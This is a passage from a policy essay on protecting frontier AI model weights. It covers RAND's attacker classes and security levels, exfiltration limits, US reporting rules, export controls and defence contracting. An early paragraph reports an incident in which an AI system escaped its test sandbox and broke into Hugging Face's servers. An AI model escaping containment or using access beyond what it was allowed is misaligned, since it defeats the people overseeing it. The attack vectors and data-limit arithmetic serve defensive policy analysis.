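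Some people defend generality. The lawyer Ilona Cohen argues in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity* that regulators often focus on today's technologies when they should design measures that can withstand change. She favours baseline standards for all AI systems and continual testing for weaknesses. For example, several governance schemes set thresholds for the computing power used in training to decide which models need extra precautions, but developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make such thresholds less effective.

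A related argument is that companies already know what to do. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that some security professionals see securing AI as no different from securing other business software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, made a similar case after a July 2026 breach in which an OpenAI system escaped its isolated environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argued that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems) and monitoring could have prevented the incident or reduced the damage. They wanted new laws to focus on immediate, demonstrated risks and to close gaps in existing law.

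In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) extended the argument to a series of breaches, one of which affected the Australian healthcare system's website. Developers did not detect most of the breaches until long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. McKinney and Python thought basic precautions would probably have prevented the breaches.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the AI in the Hugging Face case used a previously unknown flaw as well as stolen credentials, which makes the case a fair test of this claim. Nobody can fix a flaw that hasn't been found, but EFF's argument does not depend on fixing every flaw. A test environment with no route to the internet could have contained the system anyway, and close monitoring could have caught it sooner. The argument holds up well for this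 kind of accident, and it should also hold for much ordinary crime, where thieves rely on stolen passwords and unwatched systems.

EFF argues for using established practices instead of inventing new rules, but this gives less support to the recommendations of 2023 than it may seem to. Someone still has to write down which practices count, and a law that required sandboxing and monitoring would be much more specific than a promise to "invest in cybersecurity".

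Established practice is a poor guide to stopping a capable state, because most of the companies that shaped it never expected to face one. FAI found that data centre standards rarely call for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. AI developers also depend on a few hardware makers, so they have little leverage to demand safer chips and firmware. Gekker and colleagues count protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. A court or regulator that judged a developer by industry norms could find its security reasonable even if it was too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights.

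EFF's preference for acting on demonstrated risks is a further difficulty, because waiting for a public case of weight theft could delay a rule for a long time.

Detailed lists do not fully solve this problem either. Mitch and colleagues sketch a strict regime in which Congress would make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, but they would still let companies choose how to meet the toughest requirements, those against state attackers, because the best methods are still developing. At that level, a rule can require a company to withstand a particular kind of attacker and to test its defenses with realistic attempts at theft, but it cannot yet list every measure that would be enough.

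## 2024: five security levels matched to five kinds of attacker

On 30 May 2024, RAND (2024) published the final version of *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defined five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each, a scale that the 2023 texts had lacked.

Of the 32 experts interviewed for the paper, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government specialists in information security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The acknowledgments include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the White House adviser Anne Neuberger.

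The authors first defined the classes of attacker and listed the attack vectors. With the experts, they then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. Last, they worked out which measures a company would need against each class.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the strength of an attack its operational capacity, or OC.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
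|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's own access |
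| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can operate in several classes. RAND estimates that a top state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company therefore has to judge both which states might want its model and how badly they want it.

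The budgets understate what states can do, because each budget covers a single operation and states reuse their tools. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to find or buy. A service that already has the flaw pays very little to use it again.

Insiders fit awkwardly in OC3 because a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars but can already log in. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

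### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to emerge, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the company has not updated |
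| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
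| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Corrupting a supplier's product |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Almost anyone could carry out some of these attacks. A USB cable sold publicly for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The machine-learning category also proved realistic. *The AI Security Landscape* (Lahav and Nevo, 2025), a talk by two of the report's authors, mentioned a critical flaw that Meta had just announced in its Llama software, which let attackers run their own code on the server that held the weights.

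Supply chain attacks can reach many victims at once. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo described how a group linked to Russian intelligence got into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and hid a backdoor in its updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor. The attackers picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and had undetected access for about 14 months.

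Other attacks are realistic only for states. Lahav and Nevo pointed to a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in China to report newly discovered software flaws to the government quickly. The government can then exploit these "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. A company that can survive an attacker with two zero-days may not survive one with fifty, because that attacker can also break the monitoring software and backup defences.

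States may also know methods that nobody else does. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that electromagnetic signals from a computer screen can reveal what is on it. According to Lahav and Nevo, many states had been using such signals since the Second World War. RAND assumed that comparable secrets exist today, so its list is probably incomplete for the strongest attackers.

### The odds of success

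The experts scored each attacker class on each vector from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding less secure copies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
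| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Planting a backdoor in the access control system | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% |

In its press release, RAND (2024) gave the example of an attacker looking for an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding one, and a top state a more than 80% chance.

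These figures describe one operation against an average technology company with only widely available defences, so they are of little use for estimating the risk to a well-defended AI developer. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Repeated attempts also raise the odds, so if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will work is about 89%.

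RAND used the scores to assign each security measure to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector the measure defends against. But a score of 1 can mean any chance of success up to 20%, so a company could follow the rule and still leave a crime syndicate with almost a one-in-five chance of getting a spy hired. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, which may have closed some of these gaps.

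### Five security levels

Lahav and Nevo put the number of recommended measures at 167 across the five levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; access logs; a second login factor; software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers; hardware login keys; fake phishing emails to test staff; an outside security review |
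| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying; an insider threat programme; an elite outside team to attack the system; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; armed guards; only highly trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

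SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good security practice. RAND advised companies at SL1 to buy established security products, because a small team that builds its own is more likely to add flaws than to remove them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

From SL3 upwards, a company must assume that some of its defences will fail. An independent layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others, and testers treat the failure of any single layer as a failure of the whole system. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance to 1% and four to 0.01%. This calculation holds only if the layers share no weaknesses, so it doesn't apply to two products that run on the same flawed operating system.

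SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company's workforce if that is more. SL4 requires about 100, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level attacks. SL4 also gives the team a veto over product decisions, even commercially important ones.

RAND did not expect companies to climb the whole scale at once. It named eight priorities that frontier developers had not yet fully put in place:

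- write a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights
- keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces to the model against copying
- set up insider threat programmes
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside teams that can imitate realistic attackers
- introduce confidential computing

RAND thought companies could put most of these measures in place within about a year if they prioritized them. Confidential computing was the hardest, though the experts strongly agreed on its value.

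### Access to the weights, from SL1 to SL5

The rules on who can use the weights, and how, show what each step up the scale costs.

At SL1, the company gives access to the weights only to the groups of employees who need it, and records which account used them and when. Employees sign in with a password and a second factor, usually a text message or an app. Someone with access can still copy the files, and the log helps only if somebody reviews it.

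SL2 still lets the whole development team have access, but everyone needs a physical security key and must use it again once about a minute has passed since their last login. The system records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. The company also either prevents researchers from making stray copies or regularly searches its network for any they have made.

The biggest change for researchers comes at SL3, where even authorised employees can no longer read the weights directly. They can send requests through an interface that returns the model's answers, run their own code on a server that releases very little data, or work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggested limits of 100 people for the restricted server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making full copies. Making a full copy also requires approval from several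 people, including a senior executive. Nobody has permanent access, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code.

At SL4, the weights are stored on physically separate machines, and every connection to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. Any change to the interface's code takes effect only after at least 24 hours so other employees can object, which stops an intruder from approving a malicious change overnight with two stolen accounts. Two people together cannot reach the machines without further approval. People with direct access go through a vetting programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff.

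At SL5, nobody interacts with the system alone. Training and some research take place on a completely isolated network. For customers, the model would run inside sealed devices that can answer questions but cannot release the weights to anyone, including the company's own engineers. RAND knew of no such device.

Security measures start to hinder legitimate work well before SL5. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, fails the SL3 rule because it gives full access to the weights. A measure against theft can therefore also slow safety research. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and research by letting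 researchers run experiments without reading the weights.

### A limit that an inspector can measure

Suppose that a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and that the system holding them is allowed to send out at most 20 gigabytes a day. A thief would need at least 100 days to send out a full copy. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send 21 gigabytes in one day.

The figure of 100 days assumes, among other things, that the limit applies to all accounts combined. If the company instead allows 20 gigabytes a day for each account, a thief with ten accounts needs only ten days. RAND's illustration for SL3 has this problem. It suggests keeping the total below 1% of the weights' size per year, but also mentions a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts. Together those accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of this model.

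Another assumption is that the limit holds during an attack. An intruder who controls the server may be able to switch off a software limit, so SL4 requires a hardware limit, such as a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. A hardware limit still wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive.

The calculation also assumes that the thief needs all 2 terabytes. RAND warned that a smaller or less precise copy may work well enough, and advised companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller. The table applies this advice to the example and to RAND's suggested limits.

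| Limit | Amount allowed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20 GB a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| SL3, for one kind of interface | Under 1% of the weights a year (20 GB) | Over 100 years | Over 10 years |
| SL4, for all continuous connections | 5% of the weights a year (100 GB) | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, for everything leaving the isolated network | 50 GB a month | 40 months | 4 months |

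For a model of this size, SL5's fixed limit is looser than SL4's percentage limit, and it would become stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes. SL5 makes up for this by requiring several people to approve each transfer. RAND offered the SL3 and SL4 percentages only as examples and called for more research on where to set the SL4 limit. Such limits can also be looser than they look, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026).

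A delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for 14 months, long enough to send out this model four times at 20 gigabytes a day.

A limit this low would also be hard to combine with a popular product. Twenty gigabytes of plain text is roughly 3.3 billion words, or about 33 words per user for a service with 100 million daily users. A company could set such a limit for a research system but would need a much higher one for its public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

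### How reliable the levels are

The odds are based on expert judgement. RAND described each score as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND rejected an estimate when known attacks contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. That check works poorly for the strongest states, whose operations rarely become public.

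The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed on basic points about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores for top states and the contents of SL4 and SL5 therefore deserve much less confidence than the lower half of the scale, even though the tables present both with the same precision.

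RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. It defined an SL5 system cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers. The necessary hardware might take about five years to develop and put in place, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. So in 2024, no developer could have protected an internet-connected model from the most determined states.

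The report also contains little about threats from a company's own government. Most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret. RAND acknowledged that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

RAND said its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A security team might reach the same result by other means, and a fixed list could distract it from weaknesses specific to its own systems. Some of the measures would also be hard to enforce as rules. An inspector can count the people who can copy the weights, but would struggle to judge whether managers promote "a security mindset". RAND did not say which models need which level, so a government that wants to require SL4 has to justify it with other evidence.

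### Why policymakers used the levels anyway

RAND wanted to create a shared language for developers and policymakers, and the levels work well as one. Lahav and Nevo explained that an official without technical training could now tell a company that it was at SL3, broadly enough to protect against criminals, and that the government wanted it at SL5, the level needed to protect against China. The official can debate which attackers matter without having an opinion on login keys or cables.

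There were also few alternatives to RAND's levels. General guides such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had moved away from fixed levels and left each organisation to set its own requirements. RAND considered that reasonable when a company risks only its own money. It becomes a problem when a theft could harm the public, because two companies can follow the same guide and end up with very different ideas of adequate security. Several developers had published frontier frameworks that often defined their safety levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but these did not yet contain the concrete security plans that RAND's lists provided.

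Much of the early use came from researchers who advise governments, many of them at RAND itself. Mitch and colleagues used the measures for SL2 to SL4 to look for gaps in existing standards, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels for algorithmic insights on the same five attacker classes. Their use of the scale shows that it was convenient, but is not independent evidence that the measures work. Lahav and Nevo said in February 2025 that companies had not done enough about many of the report's warnings, and that someone still had to work out properly what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost.

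A policymaker who writes "SL3" into a rule also has to decide whether the rule requires a result or specific measures. RAND defined SL3 as a system that can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, and then listed the measures it thought would achieve this. A company could adopt every measure on the list and still have an employee steal its weights. A rule that requires specific measures would also need far more detail than RAND gave, which is why specialists expanded SL3 and SL5 into long lists of individual controls in 2026.

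## 2023 to 2025: federal reporting duties, export controls and procurement

The US government placed its first legal duties on AI developers while RAND was still working on its security levels. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models.

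### The duty to report

Companies had to tell the government who owned and held the weights of each covered model, and what physical and digital measures protected those weights. They also had to describe how they protected training runs against "sophisticated threats" and submit the results of safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

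The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Commerce chose a different threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Commerce relied on the part of the act that lets the government gather information, including for studies of what industry can contribute. The department could therefore require companies to answer its questions, but the order did not require them to protect their weights in any particular way.

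On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed requiring regular reports. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. Commerce would then send questions, including some about how the company protects model weights. The company would have 30 days to answer and another 14 days to correct any incomplete answers.

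Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The number of companies was so low because almost no model in use at the time had needed that much computing power. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

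President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not yet finalized the quarterly rule, and the draft cited the order as part of its authority. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later president could use it to ask the same questions as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

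### Reporting security without requiring it

A company could have complied with the order by truthfully reporting that it kept its weights on an unencrypted laptop.

The reports would still have shown the government which companies held frontier weights and how well those companies guarded them. Commerce also planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for defence products, so a company with poor security might have lost sales. Answering might also have helped companies improve their security, since a company has to find all the copies of its weights before it can describe how it protects them.

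But the reports would have put little public pressure on companies, because Commerce had to keep the answers confidential. Customers, investors and rivals would not have learned about the laptop. Secrecy kept the answers from thieves, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the January 2024 survey led any company to improve its security.

Collecting the answers created another risk, because a single government office would have held descriptions of the defences of every frontier developer in the country, which foreign intelligence services would want. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

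The answers would also have been hard to compare, because the draft gave officials no scale for ranking them. One company might have written three pages about encryption and another three pages about guards. RAND's final security levels had been public for more than three months by then, and Commerce could have asked each company which level it met. The draft's open-ended list of topics left room for such a question, but the draft did not mention the levels.

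### Export licences for weights

In its last months, the Biden administration turned to national security powers. *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a White House national security memorandum of 24 October, made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. It gave instructions to officials, including the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency, but placed no duties on companies.

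The next step did affect companies. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights.

A company would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any other country if the model had taken 10^26 or more operations to train. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied destinations, such as the UK, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse the rest. It said it was this strict because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single diverted copy could spread around the world.

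The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal such a model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. The rule also covered foreign developers that trained models on chips made with US technology. Customers abroad could still use any model through an app or an online interface.

A licence requirement can protect models from theft only indirectly, because a spy who copies a model will not apply for a licence. It can reduce the number of places where legitimate copies exist, and it lets the government set security conditions for those places.

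### Security conditions for data centres abroad

Under the rule, a company headquartered in the US or one of the 18 allied destinations could keep controlled weights in most other countries without a licence if the site met security conditions. This exemption did not cover China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same security conditions applied to "validated end users", data centre operators that the bureau had approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips.

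The conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* were far more detailed than anything in the 2023 pledges.

| Area | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| General controls | Meet NIST SP 800-53 to the standard of FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for cloud services, plus nine further controls |
| Outside check | Have an accredited assessor certify this every year and make the certificate available to the bureau |
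| Building | Have no windows in the main server areas; keep a constant patrol, or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response |
| Storage | Keep weights on devices that no other organisation uses |
| Interfaces | Work out how much data each interface needs to release, then monitor and limit it |
| Staff | Vet people with unescorted access; exclude anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country; run an insider threat programme |

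Because there was no standard for weights, the drafters cited general standards and added a few clauses of their own. They also required operators to follow every best practice in the National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which was otherwise voluntary advice. Operators had to put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-sensitivity category as the weights.

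The clause on interfaces was the most original. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions and secure it against extraction. For a 2-terabyte model, the threshold is about 11 gigabytes a day. An interface limited to 10 gigabytes a day would be exempt, because a full copy would take 200 days.

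As with RAND's illustration for SL3, a thief could get around the clause by using several interfaces at once or by sending a compressed copy. It was also much looser than the 1% a year that RAND had suggested, since almost two full copies a year could leave through an interface before the extra requirement applied.

The conditions did not specify which class of attacker a site had to withstand. Each operator had to analyse its own threats, although the staff rules were clearly aimed at spies from embargoed countries. An assessor could fairly easily check for windows and shared devices, but would have had no agreed way to judge whether the whole site could resist a foreign intelligence service.

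### Were these the first specific requirements?

A predecessor to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, opened the validated end-user programme to data centres in October 2024. One aim was to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centres that house advanced AI systems, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

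The earlier rule governed who could receive chips. A site that met its conditions would probably also have protected any weights stored there, but the bureau did not control weights until January 2025. The diffusion rule's clauses on dedicated devices and interface limits dealt with weights specifically, so it was probably the first federal text to set specific requirements for protecting model weights, though not the first to set security conditions for AI data centres.

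The export controls also left out the most obvious target, model weights stored in the United States. An American developer that kept its weights there was not exporting anything, so it needed no licence and did not have to meet the detailed conditions for storing weights abroad. Protection of those weights still depended on voluntary promises.

The bureau argued that storing a model abroad increases the risk of theft, even in an allied country. Export law gave the bureau power over models sent abroad but no comparable power over those kept in the United States. A rule for domestic sites would have needed a different legal basis, probably a new act of Congress.

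### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Chip companies such as NVIDIA had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The rescission included the security conditions for weights, which were a small part of a rule about chips.

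Commerce could not repeal the diffusion rule by press release, however. It said in one version of the announcement that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress.

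The January 2026 deadline therefore passed with the security conditions still formally in force. In February 2026 Commerce sent the White House a final rule to replace parts of the diffusion rule, but withdrew it in March without publicly explaining why, according to Chemical Facility Security News. In August the regulations still contained the limits on interfaces and the ban on windows.

The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the control on weights, the licence exception that depended on the security conditions, and the validated end-user programme for data centres. The replacement rule mainly concerns chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it targets "remote access", in which, for example, a Chinese company rents computing power from a data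 centre in a third country. The rule could make it harder for a thief in China to find enough chips to run a stolen model at scale, but it does not protect the weights. After the repeal, no general licence requirement applied to frontier weights, although the government had issued a separate export order on Anthropic's models earlier in 2026.

The repeal probably had little immediate effect on theft, since Commerce had never enforced the conditions and they did not apply to most weights kept in the US. But it also meant the government lost a chance to learn from them. If even a few sites had gone through the yearly assessment, officials would have found out which clauses an assessor could check, how much compliance cost, and whether the interface limits were workable.

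### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the US to export its "full AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, as quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The plan treated exports mainly as an opportunity, whereas the diffusion rule had treated each copy of a frontier model abroad as a risk. However, the plan also called for stronger enforcement against the diversion of chips.

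The plan recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST would lead the work, with help from industry. The plan also encouraged agencies to use classified computing facilities more, and proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats.

These passages assigned tasks to agencies but imposed no obligations on companies. The new standards were for data centres serving the military and intelligence agencies, which need more security than most commercial sites. They could still affect commercial developers if a later law or contract cited them.

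### Requirements for defence contractors

In July 2023 Anthropic suggested making security a condition of selling AI to the government. Congress took up a version of this idea in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Defense Department to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. The department must then write the framework into its contract rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its programme for checking contractors' security. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the requirements will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

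Because this duty is in a statute, a president cannot revoke it on the first day of a new term. A contractor that fails to comply could lose business, which is a stronger incentive than any that came with the reporting order. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, expects it to give suppliers a commercial reason to protect models against theft and tampering.

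Congress left the content of the security requirements to the Defense Department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the department must weigh the costs of those requirements against their benefits. The department could therefore choose measures anywhere between ordinary good practice and RAND's upper levels. The legal site Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon may implement some of the act's AI provisions with less emphasis on safety than Congress intended, but considers the two broadly aligned on cybersecurity.

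Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy for securing AI and a review of the department's current practices and their gaps. In August 2026 the department had not yet sent Congress the results, which were due by the end of the month, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1513 gives contractors no specific measures to comply with until the department completes the framework and puts it into its contracts.

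How well the framework protects a model will depend largely on which copies it covers. A developer could run a well-guarded copy for the Pentagon while its researchers used the same weights on a less secure system, which a thief would target instead. Because the act covers contractors that develop AI as well as those that host it, the department may be able to extend its requirements to the developer's own systems. But a company that earns most of its money from other customers might decide that the contract was not worth the delay to its research and products.

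## 2025: what security rules in other industries show

The Defense Department tightened its certification programme, which will soon cover AI, after auditors found suppliers breaking the existing security rules. Other American industries have had similar trouble. In the 2025 report that also looked for gaps in technical standards, Mitch and colleagues studied eight security regimes to work out what a regime for frontier AI would need.

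| Industry | Regime | Who runs it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), until 2023 | High-risk chemical sites |
| Electricity | Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The industry body NERC, with a federal regulator | The power grid |
| Nuclear power | Licensing under the Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear power plants |
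| Classified contracts | National Industrial Security Program | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Secret and Top Secret information |
| Defence suppliers | A clause in defence contracts | Defense Department | Sensitive but unclassified military information |
| Federal cloud services | FedRAMP | General Services Administration | Government data held by cloud companies |
| Health records | HIPAA, a 1996 law | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Patients' records |
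| Payment cards | PCI DSS | A card industry council | Card data |

The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office. A bigger limitation is that little public data exists on how secure the companies in these regimes are, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime gives the best protection. They could identify a regime's failures, often from government audit reports, but a regime that nobody audited might look better than one that had been audited.

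They concluded that a regime needs an institution with enough staff and legal power, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for companies that don't comply. All eight regimes had some version of all four, and their failures show what happens when one of the four is weak.

### Staff and legal powers

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. That led to the creation of NERC. Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not follow them. NERC lobbied for more authority, and after the grid's largest blackout, in 2003, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed it to penalise companies.

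The promises AI companies made in 2023 resemble those early electricity standards, but unlike a blackout, a model theft could stay secret.

Security rules also achieve little if regulators lack the staff to apply them. HIPAA covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, HHS, which enforces it, lost 30% of its investigative staff and at one point had only 60 investigators, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, also fell behind, and some agencies got tired of waiting and used unapproved services.

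### Checking what companies say

For years, the Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own security. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with a sample of 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, some because their contracts had expired and others because they kept no sensitive information on their own systems. At the remaining nine, auditors found deficiencies in basic measures such as multifactor authentication, strong passwords and fixing known flaws.

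The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show how many of the 12,075 had the same problems. The auditors' findings about the department itself apply more widely. Its contracting offices had no process for checking that suppliers had the required controls, and they did not always know which suppliers held sensitive information. In a later audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General again found suppliers without required controls and again blamed contracting officers for not checking. Many suppliers now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

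Health regulators did carry out audits, but these were few and narrow. HHS audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, or about one in 5,000 of those that HIPAA covers. Bricker Graydon's *HHS OCR announces results of most recent round of HIPAA audits*, a law firm's summary, reports that HHS found widespread noncompliance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that these audits had tested only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards. HHS carried out no more of these audits through the end of 2020.

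Automated checks can fail too. PCI DSS relies partly on software that scans a company's network for known flaws. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed these flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

### Penalties, and a regime that lost them

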